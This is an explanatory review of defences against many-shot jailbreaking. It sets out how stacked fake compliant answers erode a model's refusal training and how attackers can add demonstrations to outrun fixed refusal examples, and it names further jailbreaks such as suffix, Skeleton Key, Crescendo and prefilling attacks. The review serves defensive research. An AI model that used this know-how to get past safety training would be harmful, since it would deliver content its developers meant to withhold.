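# Inference-time defences against harmful in-context demonstrations

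## How harmful examples in a prompt work, and where a defence can act

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token from the text so far. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker fills the prompt with questions the model should refuse, follows each with an answer presented as an assistant's, and puts the real question at the end. Given enough of these examples, a model often answers a question it would have refused without them.

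Inference-time defences counter harmful examples in a prompt while the model is running. They don't change the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and mostly work on the prompt. The provider (the company that hosts the model) can add examples of refusal or a warning, screen prompts with a classifier, or rewrite them. How well these defences can work depends on why the harmful examples affect the model.

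### Examples against refusal training

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers first showed it in 2020 with GPT-3. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) illustrate it with translation in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. After a list of English words paired with their French equivalents, the model translates the next English word without being told to. Each question-and-answer example is called a shot. In-context learning is useful because people can show a model what they want when describing it would be tedious.

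Refusal training happens earlier and, unlike examples in a prompt, changes the weights. Developers fine-tune the model on conversations where an assistant behaves as they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Role markers, usually special tokens, show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that training treats the two differently. Text marked as the assistant's is nearly always well behaved because training optimises it, while text marked as the user's may contain anything.

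*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) summarises some evidence from Qi and colleagues (2025) that safety training mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a refusal depends heavily on how the answer begins, and a prompt full of answers that begin by complying influences that same part of the answer.

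The attack has a simple shape. Write q for a harmful question, a for an answer that complies with it, and Q for the question that the attacker actually wants answered. The prompt is then:

q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₙ aₙ Q

Each question-answer pair in the prompt is a harmful demonstration. When the model reaches the final question, refusal training makes a refusal probable, while in-context learning makes a compliant answer probable, because every earlier question was followed by one. With a handful of demonstrations, the model usually still refuses. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) named the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and tested it with hundreds of demonstrations. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five demonstrations failed to elicit harmful answers about violence, deception and similar misuse, but 256 consistently succeeded.

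One theoretical account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Training sets the model's initial odds for what kind of text it is continuing, and each example shifts those odds. Anil and colleagues cite a result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, if models do work this way, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of. The result depends on this assumption, but it explains why attackers benefit from more room in the prompt.

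*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested whether models learn from demonstrations only that the assistant always complies, in which case harmless examples would also help an attacker. The study mixed harmful demonstrations with ordinary helpful exchanges in varying proportions, and the two kinds of example were not interchangeable in any of the four open-weight models tested (models whose weights anyone can download). Harmless examples lowered compliance with harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, made no significant difference in OLMo-3.1-32B, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B.

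The effect of harmless examples seems to depend on how the model was trained. An earlier checkpoint of the OLMo model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, became more compliant with harmful requests after harmless examples, but this effect disappeared after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is mildly good news for defenders, since it suggests that they need to neutralise the harmful content of the examples, and that a long prompt of ordinary examples is not dangerous in itself. However, Anil and colleagues found that the effect of harmful examples can carry over to a topic that none of them covered, so comparing the topic of the examples with that of the final question will not reliably expose an attack.

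### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the strength of the attack grows with the number of demonstrations in a regular way:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. To get it, one takes the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, takes the logarithm and flips the sign, then averages over many prompts. A low NLL is therefore bad for the defender. For a one-word answer an NLL of 5 means a probability of about 0.7%, and an NLL of 0.01 means about 99%. The other symbols are:

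- n, the number of harmful demonstrations in the prompt;
- C, the height of the curve, or how much resistance the attacker faces with few shots;
- α, the exponent, or how quickly that resistance drains away as shots accumulate (each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α));
- K, a floor, the resistance that would remain however long the prompt became.

When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line that starts at an intercept of log C and falls with slope α, the exponent in the formula. Anil and colleagues read the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no demonstrations. However, the formula diverges at n = 0, and their appendix offers a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. The variant is finite at n = 0 and fits better at small n.

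Lowering the exponent α helps a defender much more than raising the intercept C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is zero, that an attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 1, and that C is 8 and α is 0.5. The attacker then needs 64 demonstrations. Doubling C to 16 raises this to 256, which is inconvenient for the attacker but still fits easily into a modern context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Leaving C at 8 and halving α to 0.25 raises it to 4,096, and if α reached zero, adding demonstrations would have no effect. Raising the intercept therefore only increases the number of demonstrations needed, and how much that helps depends on the prompt length the provider permits. Anil and colleagues concede that it may be enough for a model with a short context window, but add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other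 jailbreaks. They prefer defences that lower the exponent or raise the floor K.

The paper's appendix derives a power law from a toy model with a single attention head, the component of a language model that gathers information from earlier tokens. The head spreads its attention evenly over the n shots, apart from a share c/(n + c), with c a constant, that goes to a token at the very start of the text. As n grows, this share shrinks and the head's output approaches the average of what the shots contribute. If every shot is identical, the gap between the output and its limit closes like 1/n, which gives α = 1. If the shots vary around a common task, as real examples do, the central limit theorem makes the gap close like 1/√n, which gives α = 1/2. The derivation shows only that a power law is unsurprising, because the paper left it to later work to check whether anything like this happens inside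 a real model.

The most important finding for defence is that performance on harmless tasks also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues tested this by giving the base version of Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common sense. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's plain-language summary of the research, calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. Someone who pastes fifty labelled customer complaints into a prompt so that the model will label the fifty-first relies on the same kind of curve as the attacker. If the same mechanism produces both, a defence that lowers the exponent on every task will also stop ordinary examples from working. Anil and colleagues state this conditionally, and the similar curves suggest a shared mechanism but do not prove one.

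Harmful demonstrations are a harder problem in larger models. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from these demonstrations. Larger models also tend to be better at in-context learning in general.

### Where a defender can act

Suppose a customer sends a prompt with 128 harmful demonstrations and one question to a company's hosted model. The customer probably uses the API, because consumer products such as ChatGPT did not let people insert an invented dialogue history, as Anil and colleagues noted in 2024. The text passes through software the company controls before it reaches the model.

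The company can inspect the prompt with a classifier, which may be a second, smaller model. If the classifier flags the text as a likely many-shot attack, the company blocks the prompt or handles it more strictly. A cruder method is to reject any prompt over a set number of tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that a short context window would prevent the attack entirely, but it does not want to take long inputs away from other users.

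The company can also rewrite the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery studied a version they call input sanitisation, in which software removes role markers from the user's text. The hypothesis is that these markers make it easier for the model to pick up the pattern of question and compliant answer. Other methods change the wording itself. All of these methods risk changing what a legitimate user meant.

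The company can add its own text before or after the user's prompt. Text before the prompt might be an instruction or, as in the In-Context Defense, a set of refusal demonstrations. Text after the prompt comes between the attacker's question and the model's answer. The Cautionary Warning Defense puts warnings in both places. Dai and Patel found a strong recency bias, in which later demonstrations influenced the model more than earlier ones. This gives some reason to expect text at the end to have more effect, but they varied the order of compliant examples and did not test warnings or refusals.

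Finally, the software puts the whole text into the model's chat format and the model runs. A defender who hosts the model can still intervene by adding a vector to its internal activations, a technique called activation steering. Ackerman and Panickssery tried several versions of it against many-shot prompts. Each was either too weak to matter or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary use of the context.

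Retraining is a separate remedy because it takes place before any prompt arrives. In 2024, Anil and colleagues trained models further, both in the usual way and on many-shot prompts paired with harmless replies. This raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged, so longer prompts still succeeded. Ackerman and Panickssery later found that fine-tuning can flatten the exponent, at least in Llama-3.1-8B with up to 48 shots. They attribute the difference to their training data, which included prompts with imitation role markers.

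Every defence on this route except retraining assumes that someone trustworthy runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software around it and can leave the defences out. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that this favours fine-tuning, though they also note that someone with a copy of the weights can undo safety fine-tuning.

### Measuring attack success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test questions that the model answers, so it depends on how answers are identified. The method that takes the least compute is to search each response for refusal strings, which are stock phrases of apology or inability, and count a success if none appears. A judge model takes more compute and rates the response to each question against written criteria. Under one widely used set, StrongREJECT, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific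 (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores (s + c − 2)/8. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a response counts as a success only if the two ratings add up to more than 6.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the scoring method changes an attack's measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses by refusal strings, by a fine-tuned classifier, and by a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT criteria. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by refusal strings, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. When they read the responses that the classifier's scorer had picked for one model, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated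 the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal phrase.

One of the eight attacks placed twenty harmful demonstrations before the question. Each cell below gives the success rate of the plain request, then the rate with the demonstrations added.

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strings | 0% → 0% | 30% → 40% | 8% → 2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% → 0% | 4% → 4% | 0% → 0% |
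| Qwen3 judge | 0% → 0% | 24% → 44% | 0% → 2% |

On Vicuna, the only one of the three models where much happened, the demonstrations added ten points, nothing, or twenty points depending on the judge. The Qwen3 judge counted Vicuna as answering about a quarter of the plain requests, so the examples do not account for all of the 44%. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for these differences and did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so the table shows that the judges disagree but not which is right.

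Better-validated judges still disagree, but less. Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 with about a dozen labelled examples to recognise refusals, and it matched human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 responses. In their separate replication on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, GPT-4's judgements agreed with the benchmark's own labels 91% of the time. When they differed, it was usually the HarmBench label that indicated harm, and manual inspection suggested that these labels were often false alarms. Ackerman and Panickssery had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge the same responses. Their ratings were within a few points of each other in nearly every condition, but in one, where the prompts encouraged insulting users, Claude rated 27% of the responses appropriate and GPT-4 rated 46%.

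More attempts also make a harmful answer more likely. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is about 60% for p = 1% and 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, with no jailbreak and an ordinary randomness setting. For half of the requests, the Qwen3 judge classified at least one answer as harmful.

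Measuring log-probabilities requires no judge. The researcher chooses a harmful answer in advance and computes how probable it is under the model. The negative log of this probability is the NLL in the power law. This measure detects small shifts long before the model gives any harmful answer, so it can show a defence weakening while the attack success rate is still zero. But it covers only one wording, and a model that gives the chosen answer a low probability may still comply in other words. Longer answers also have higher total NLLs, which makes figures from different datasets hard to compare. An evaluation of a defence is easiest to trust when it reports both log-probabilities and attack success rates.

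### How vulnerable undefended models are now

The 2024 results came from models that have long been superseded. In the HarmBench replication, 128 demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 2.0, while the best of the other attacks in the original HarmBench tests on that model reached 2%. Llama-3.1-8B, also from 2024, was no safer. Ackerman and Panickssery gave it as many shots as would reliably fit in its context window (28 for one dataset, 48 for the rest). Their judges found 21% to 46% of its responses inappropriate on three sets of harmful questions, and 96% to 97% on the insults.

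Dai and Patel provide the fullest evidence on models from the past year. They put up to 128 demonstrations before 1,404 harmful questions from three benchmarks and counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance. This probably overstates the harm, since useless answers count too. Compliance rose as harmful demonstrations made up more of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B (released in 2026), but stayed low throughout in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (released in 2025). Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model specifically against many-shot prompts. If they are right, training has become more effective against these prompts since 2024. But we cannot tell from tests of up to 128 shots whether it lowered the exponent or only raised the intercept, and many context windows fit far more shots.

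*JailMeter* (2026) tested eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models, using a judge that requires concrete and complete harmful content. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models overall. Smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak. These results concern jailbreaks in general and are not specific to harmful demonstrations.

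Public figures on many-shot attacks against the leading closed models are scarce. A brief search found no 2026 system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) and no evaluation by a government AI institute that gives a many-shot result, though one may well exist. The closest result is in a preprint, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), in which the attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five. That attack is more elaborate than a plain list of demonstrations, so the 94% is a poor guide to how GPT-5.4 would respond to an ordinary many-shot prompt, but it is strong evidence that harmful examples can still work on recent closed models.

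## Refusal examples placed before the user's prompt

If examples of an assistant complying make a model more likely to comply, examples of refusals might make it more likely to refuse. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed both an In-Context Attack, which puts harmful demonstrations before a harmful question, and an In-Context Defense, which puts refusal demonstrations before any user prompt. Wei, Wang and Li (2026) published a journal version covering both methods in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*.

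### The procedure

The defender does nearly all the work once, before any user arrives:

1. Collect k harmful requests.
2. Put each request to the model on its own and record the refusal.
3. Pair each request with its refusal, which gives k refusal demonstrations.
4. Place all k pairs before every user's prompt and run the model on the combined text.

The second step is easy because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model can also use the method. In the tests on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model from 2023, k was one or two.

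The model sees the same refusals whether the user wants a recipe or is attempting a jailbreak. Write p for a harmful request that the defender chose and r for the recorded refusal. When a many-shot prompt arrives, the model reads:

p₁ r₁ p₂ r₂ q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₙ aₙ Q

The attacker's whole text stands between the refusals and the final question Q.

### Results on Vicuna

The defence worked well against transferred suffix attacks, which use no demonstrations. The attacker optimises a string of tokens to make one model comply, then adds the same string to harmful requests sent to another model. Wei and colleagues found that this attack succeeded on Vicuna 60% of the time. One refusal demonstration lowered the rate to 12%, and two lowered it to 4%.

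They also tested two refusal demonstrations against their own In-Context Attack, and the results were much weaker. The last column of the table compares the attack's odds of success (successes divided by failures) with and without the defence, which makes it easier to compare attacks with different initial success rates.

| Attack on Vicuna | No defence | Two refusal demonstrations | Odds of success divided by |
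|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 60% | 4% | 36 |
| 1 harmful demonstration | 8% | 1% | 9 |
| 5 harmful demonstrations | 45% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 10 harmful demonstrations | 87% | 56% | 5 |

Even with the defence, the attack succeeded more than half the time when it used ten harmful demonstrations. This was a higher rate than five demonstrations achieved without the defence, so an attacker could more than offset the defence by using ten examples instead of five. Ten short examples take up very little of a modern context window.

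The last column doesn't follow a smooth pattern, probably in part because of noise. If the test set had about a hundred questions, the gap between 45% and 36% could easily be chance, and a rate of 1% would represent a single answer. But the defence was less effective against harmful demonstrations than against the suffix, however many demonstrations were used.

One possible reason is that the attacker optimised the suffix for a prompt without two extra exchanges at the front, and almost any change to the surrounding text might weaken it. Harmful demonstrations don't depend on exact wording in this way. Anil and colleagues later tried the In-Context Defense on Claude 2.0 against 205 harmful demonstrations, and it made little difference.

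### The theory behind a few examples

Wei and colleagues explain both methods by treating a chat model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text. The harmful distribution, P_H, tends to answer harmful requests, and the safe distribution, P_S, tends to refuse them:

P = λ · P_H + (1 − λ) · P_S

The weight λ is the harmful distribution's share before the model reads any examples. Safety training makes λ small, but the theory assumes that it never reaches zero. The claim is that the model behaves as if it had two parts, not that it literally has them.

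Examples change the weights by Bayes' rule. A compliant answer to a harmful request is more probable under P_H than under P_S, so each one in the prompt shifts weight towards P_H. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, 2.2 means about 90%, and −2.2 means about 10%. If each harmful demonstration adds Δ, then after k of them the log-odds of the harmful distribution are:

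L = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + kΔ

The argument needs three assumptions:

- **Independence:** each example adds its evidence regardless of the examples around it.
- **Stability:** examples change the weights of the two distributions, but not how each distribution would answer the final question.
- **Distinguishability:** each example is more probable under one distribution than under the other by at least some fixed margin, so Δ can't shrink towards zero.

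Theorem 4.5 of the 2023 paper concerns how many examples are then enough. The formula above gives the form of the answer. The harmful distribution's weight comes within ε of 1 once

k ≥ [ln((1 − λ)/λ) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ

Both terms in the brackets are logarithms, which is why a few examples can have a large effect. Suppose Δ is 0.7 and the attacker wants the harmful distribution to have 99% of the weight. This takes 14 harmful demonstrations if λ is 1%, and 20 if better safety training makes λ a hundred times smaller. Refusal demonstrations work the same way in reverse, with each one moving weight towards P_S.

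### How well the assumptions hold

The mixture itself has had one direct test, in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same theory to models that take images as well as text. The researchers recorded the internal activations of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as it responded to prompts with different sets of examples, then compressed the activations and fitted between one and four clusters to them. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters; lower scores are better. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813, followed by three clusters at 100,323.

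This support is weaker than it looks because prompts with different examples contain different text, which could produce separate clusters of activations even if the model had no distinct safe and harmful modes to switch between.

The refusal examples probably don't act independently. Against the suffix attack, the first refusal divided the odds of success by 11 and the second by about 3, but independent examples of similar strength would have had similar effects. Zhang and colleagues allow for overlap by subtracting a penalty for each pair of harmful demonstrations on similar topics, so in their version a varied set of examples is stronger than a repetitive one.

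The power law that Anil and colleagues measured is a bigger problem for the mixture theory, which predicts that each extra demonstration divides the remaining resistance by the same factor. With Δ at 0.7, doubling the demonstrations from 64 to 128 would divide resistance by more than a billion billion. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, the same doubling divides it by about 1.4. The mixture theory may be a reasonable approximation for the first ten demonstrations, but it greatly overstates the effect of the hundredth.

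Refusals appear to be more stable in some models than in others. Dai and Patel gave models a mixture of 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in which every answer opened with the same phrase, and checked whether the models copied it. When the phrase was a cheerful promise to help, Llama-3.1-8B opened 51.5% of its refusals with it, compared with 0.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's refusals therefore seem to come from a fixed safe distribution, while Llama's changed with the examples. This could matter even if Llama still refuses, because refusals seem to depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and one that opens with a promise to help could be easier to turn into compliance.

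Refusal demonstrations sometimes make a model less safe, so distinguishability does not always hold. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the original paper, tested the In-Context Defense against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that the defence's examples did not cover. The attack's success rate fell from 52.0% to 32.6% on a Llama model and from 65.3% to 41.2% on a Mistral model, but rose from 42.9% to 48.0% on a Qwen model. Refusals built from a different jailbreak's prompts did no better on average.

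The most detailed test from 2026 found more cases like the Qwen one. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three refusal demonstrations to a system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the conversation. One version of the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and another gave it the task of responding safely. The researchers combined 520 harmful requests with six well-known jailbreak templates, none of which uses harmful demonstrations, and a separate model judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

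| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt + refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

The refusals lowered the safe rate in six of the ten comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, and report average changes of +2.2 points with the role prompt and −8.7 with the task prompt. But the role-prompt average leaves out the reasoning model, while the task-prompt average includes it. Over all five models, the average change with the role prompt is −0.9 points. This leaves little evidence for adding refusals to a role prompt, though the evidence against adding them to a task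 prompt is still fairly strong.

Wang and colleagues suggest that examples draw the model's attention away from the task instruction. Their control gives this some support, since three harmless exchanges in place of the refusals also lowered the safe rate with the task prompt on four of the five models. On Qwen-7B-Chat the rate fell to 75.3%, lower than with the refusals. The study didn't test refusal demonstrations without a system prompt, so it doesn't replicate the In-Context Defense as Wei and colleagues designed it. The result for the reasoning model is the most worrying, because many current models reason before they answer, but it comes from one small model.

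### Matching the attacker's count

The theorem deals with prompts that contain one kind of example. A defended many-shot prompt contains two kinds, and the mixture theory extends to it easily. With H harmful demonstrations worth u each and R refusal demonstrations worth v each, the log-odds become:

L = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + H·u − R·v

Zhang and colleagues published a formula of this form, in which safe examples count as evidence against the harmful distribution.

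The following numbers are an invented illustration that extends Wei and colleagues' theorem and appears in neither paper. Let λ be 0.01 and let every example of either kind shift the log-odds by 0.7. Assume also that the harmful distribution always complies and the safe one never does, so that the weight on the harmful distribution is the probability of compliance. With no examples the log-odds are −4.6. Ten harmful demonstrations add 7, and the refusals then subtract from the total:

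| Harmful demonstrations | Refusal demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | −4.6 | 1% |

Two refusals help a little, but it takes ten to return the model to its original behaviour. To cancel H harmful demonstrations, the defender needs R = H·u/v refusals, where u is the strength of each harmful demonstration and v is the strength of each refusal. If the two are equally strong, the defender needs one refusal per harmful demonstration, and the attacker can offset a fixed pair of refusals by adding two more harmful demonstrations. In terms of the power law, adding a fixed pair is like raising the intercept while the attacker can still lengthen the prompt.

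The Vicuna results roughly agree with this. Without the defence, each added harmful demonstration between one and ten raised Vicuna's log-odds of complying by about 0.48 on average. If each refusal example lowered the log-odds by the same amount, two would have cut the success rates against one, five and ten demonstrations to about 3%, 24% and 72%. The measured rates were 1%, 36% and 56%, so the defence did better than predicted against one and ten demonstrations and worse against five.

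Interpolating between the undefended rates suggests that about six harmful demonstrations would reach 56% with no defence. The defended model reached that rate at ten shots, so the two refusals cancelled about four demonstrations. At five shots they cancelled less than one. Three pairs of rates from one old model can't settle how strong a refusal is compared with a harmful demonstration, but they don't suggest that two refusals could counter dozens of harmful examples.

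Matching is more plausible if the value of examples grows with the logarithm of their number, as the power law suggests it might. Dai and Patel modelled compliance with a formula of this kind, with one term for the logarithm of the number of harmful demonstrations and another for harmless ones. If refusals also followed this rule and were as strong as harmful demonstrations, two refusals would make the attacker use about three times as many examples, rather than just two more. The attacker can still fit that many in a long context window, though, and full cancellation still requires equal numbers.

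A provider could count the question-and-answer pairs in each prompt and add the same number of refusals. This would need a large stock of varied refusals, since repetitive ones probably help less. It would also fail against an attacker who fills more than half of the context window, because the matching refusals would not fit.

### Whether order matters

The formula for mixed prompts is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the examples. If the same were true of real models, refusals at the start of a prompt would work as well as refusals next to the attacker's question.

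*PANDAS* (2025), a paper on strengthening many-shot attacks, gives some support for this when all the examples are of the same kind. It describes a small experiment that shuffled the harmful demonstrations in 30 successful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Most of the prompts still worked, and prompts that had failed before shuffling still failed.

Mixed prompts behave differently because of the recency bias that Dai and Patel found. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B, while GPT-OSS-20B resisted every ordering. Putting the harmful examples in the middle was about as ineffective as putting them first, so compliance seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the question.

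The In-Context Defense places its refusal examples before the user's prompt, so the examples closest to the question are all the attacker's. If the bias toward examples near the question also applies to refusals, the defence puts them where they have the least effect. A defender could try putting them after the attacker's text instead.

### Retrieved and generated examples

Most later variants still add text before the prompt but choose it more carefully. Chen and colleagues replace the fixed examples with retrieved ones. Their method, Safety Context Retrieval, starts from a store of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the defender applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs each resulting prompt with a refusal, and adds these pairs to the store. For every user prompt, a separate retrieval model finds the most similar entries,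 and the software places them before the prompt.

Refusals that match the attack work much better than general ones. Against Skeleton Key, fixed refusals lowered the average success rate across three models from 53.4% to 40.6%, while four refusals written for that attack lowered it to below 10%. For Skeleton Key and one other attack, the system retrieved the right kind of example nearly every time once the store held 8 to 16 of them, even among 50,000 other entries. Retrieval was less accurate for an attack that translates requests into another language.

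The mixture theory can fit this result by giving matched examples a larger value of v, but would not have predicted it, since under the theory any refusal should count as evidence for the safe distribution. The method also depends on someone first noticing the new attack.

Harmful demonstrations would be awkward for this system to handle, and Chen and colleagues did not include them in the three new attacks they simulated. Under their recipe, each refusal example for a 128-shot attack would be a complete 128-shot prompt followed by a refusal, and four of those would take up much of the context window. They might work well, because the model would see an assistant refusing right after a long run of compliant answers. A search found no test of this, and no independent repeat of the ten-shot Vicuna test on a model from 2025 or 2026.

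Other variants change what the added text contains. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) has a language model write the defence. The model receives two similar jailbreak prompts, one that failed and one that succeeded, along with the defences that didn't stop the second. It identifies why the second succeeded and writes a new instruction for the system prompt. Defenders place this instruction before the user's prompt, as they would a refusal demonstration.

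*No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) examines attackers who write the first words of the assistant's answer, which some APIs allow. It argues that the In-Context Defense's examples do not work against this attack. That makes sense if a refusal depends on how the answer opens, because an ordinary refusal demonstration shows the model how to begin a refusal, and here the attacker has already written the beginning. The paper instead studies "adversative" demonstrations, which are built around a change of direction, such as one introduced by "but" or "however". These might also help against harmful demonstrations, which make a compliant opening more likely, although the attacker in that case doesn't control the opening words directly.

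Zhang and colleagues found that adding the same safe examples to every prompt lowered models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Their defence first uses a separate detector to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a prompt is to produce harmful output. Prompts below a lower threshold go to the model unchanged, and the system refuses those above an upper threshold. Only prompts in between receive the added safe examples. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier in-context defences achieve with the same number of added examples. Against a long many-shot prompt, though, the defence would depend mostly on the detector. If the prompt scores above the upper threshold, the system refuses without using any examples. If it scores between the thresholds, the harmful demonstrations would still outnumber the added examples.

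## A single refusal example placed after the question

SafeEnd, a defence published in May 2026, puts a single refusal demonstration after the user's question instead of at the start of the prompt, where the In-Context Defense puts its demonstrations. Its developers report much larger reductions in attack success than earlier prompt-based defences achieved. They explain these reductions by treating in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning, but this explanation has serious gaps.

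### The procedure

The defender chooses one harmful request, p, and one refusal, r, and adds the pair to the end of every prompt. When a many-shot prompt arrives, the model reads:

q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₙ aₙ Q p r

SafeEnd used the same request and refusal for every attack, model and benchmark tested. In the example, a user asks how to get around a system's security checks, and the assistant apologises, declines and refers the user to security guidelines. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

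It is unclear what the model should write next, because the prompt ends with an answer. The developers specify the order of the text but not where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and two layouts are plausible.

In one layout, a single user message contains the whole sequence. Anil and colleagues sent their many-shot prompts this way, with the dialogue written out inside the message. The provider's software would add p and r at the end of the message, and the chat format would then open the assistant's turn. The model would be replying to a message in which Q is the only unanswered question.

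In the other layout, p and r are separate turns, so the role markers make r the assistant's previous reply. No user question is then pending, and the model would have to write a second reply in a row and return to Q without being asked.

The single-message layout fits better with the developers' description of SafeEnd as a change to the input alone. It also suggests how a harmless question still gets an answer. If a user asks for a soup recipe, the model reads that request and then an unrelated question about security checks that already has its reply. The recipe is the only open request, and an example of refusing something harmful gives the model little reason to refuse the recipe.

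The developers' tests on ordinary tasks support this. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of the four models in the main tests. If the models had been responding to p instead of the user's question, they would have got almost every problem wrong. This shows that the models answered the question, but not which layout they received. Anyone adopting SafeEnd should check the released code to see which layout it uses, since a refusal in the assistant's own turn may have a different effect from the same words inside a user's message.

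### Results

The developers tested SafeEnd on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. They compared it with a version of the In-Context Defense that inserts ten refusals, and with a perplexity filter, which flags prompts whose wording is so improbable that it looks like gibberish. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified each response as harmful or harmless. The table gives the success rates of the many-shot attack on HarmBench.

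| Model | No defence | In-Context Defense | Perplexity filter | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | not reported | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | not reported | 4.2% |

The In-Context Defense did about as badly as earlier evidence on long attacks suggested. The perplexity filter also did poorly, which is unsurprising because harmful demonstrations consist of ordinary, fluent sentences. SafeEnd even beat two methods that retrain the model against multi-turn attacks; those methods left Llama's rate at 25.0% and 28.0%. Its advantage was much smaller on the two closed models, which already resisted about 90% of the attacks. The AdvBench results were similar, with Llama's rate falling from 74.8% to 4.5%.

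SafeEnd also appeared to work against attacks that contain no list of harmful demonstrations. Crescendo leads a model towards a harmful answer through a gradually escalating conversation, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents to plan such a conversation. With SafeEnd, both attacks had a success rate of 0.0% on all four models and both benchmarks. Without SafeEnd, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request.

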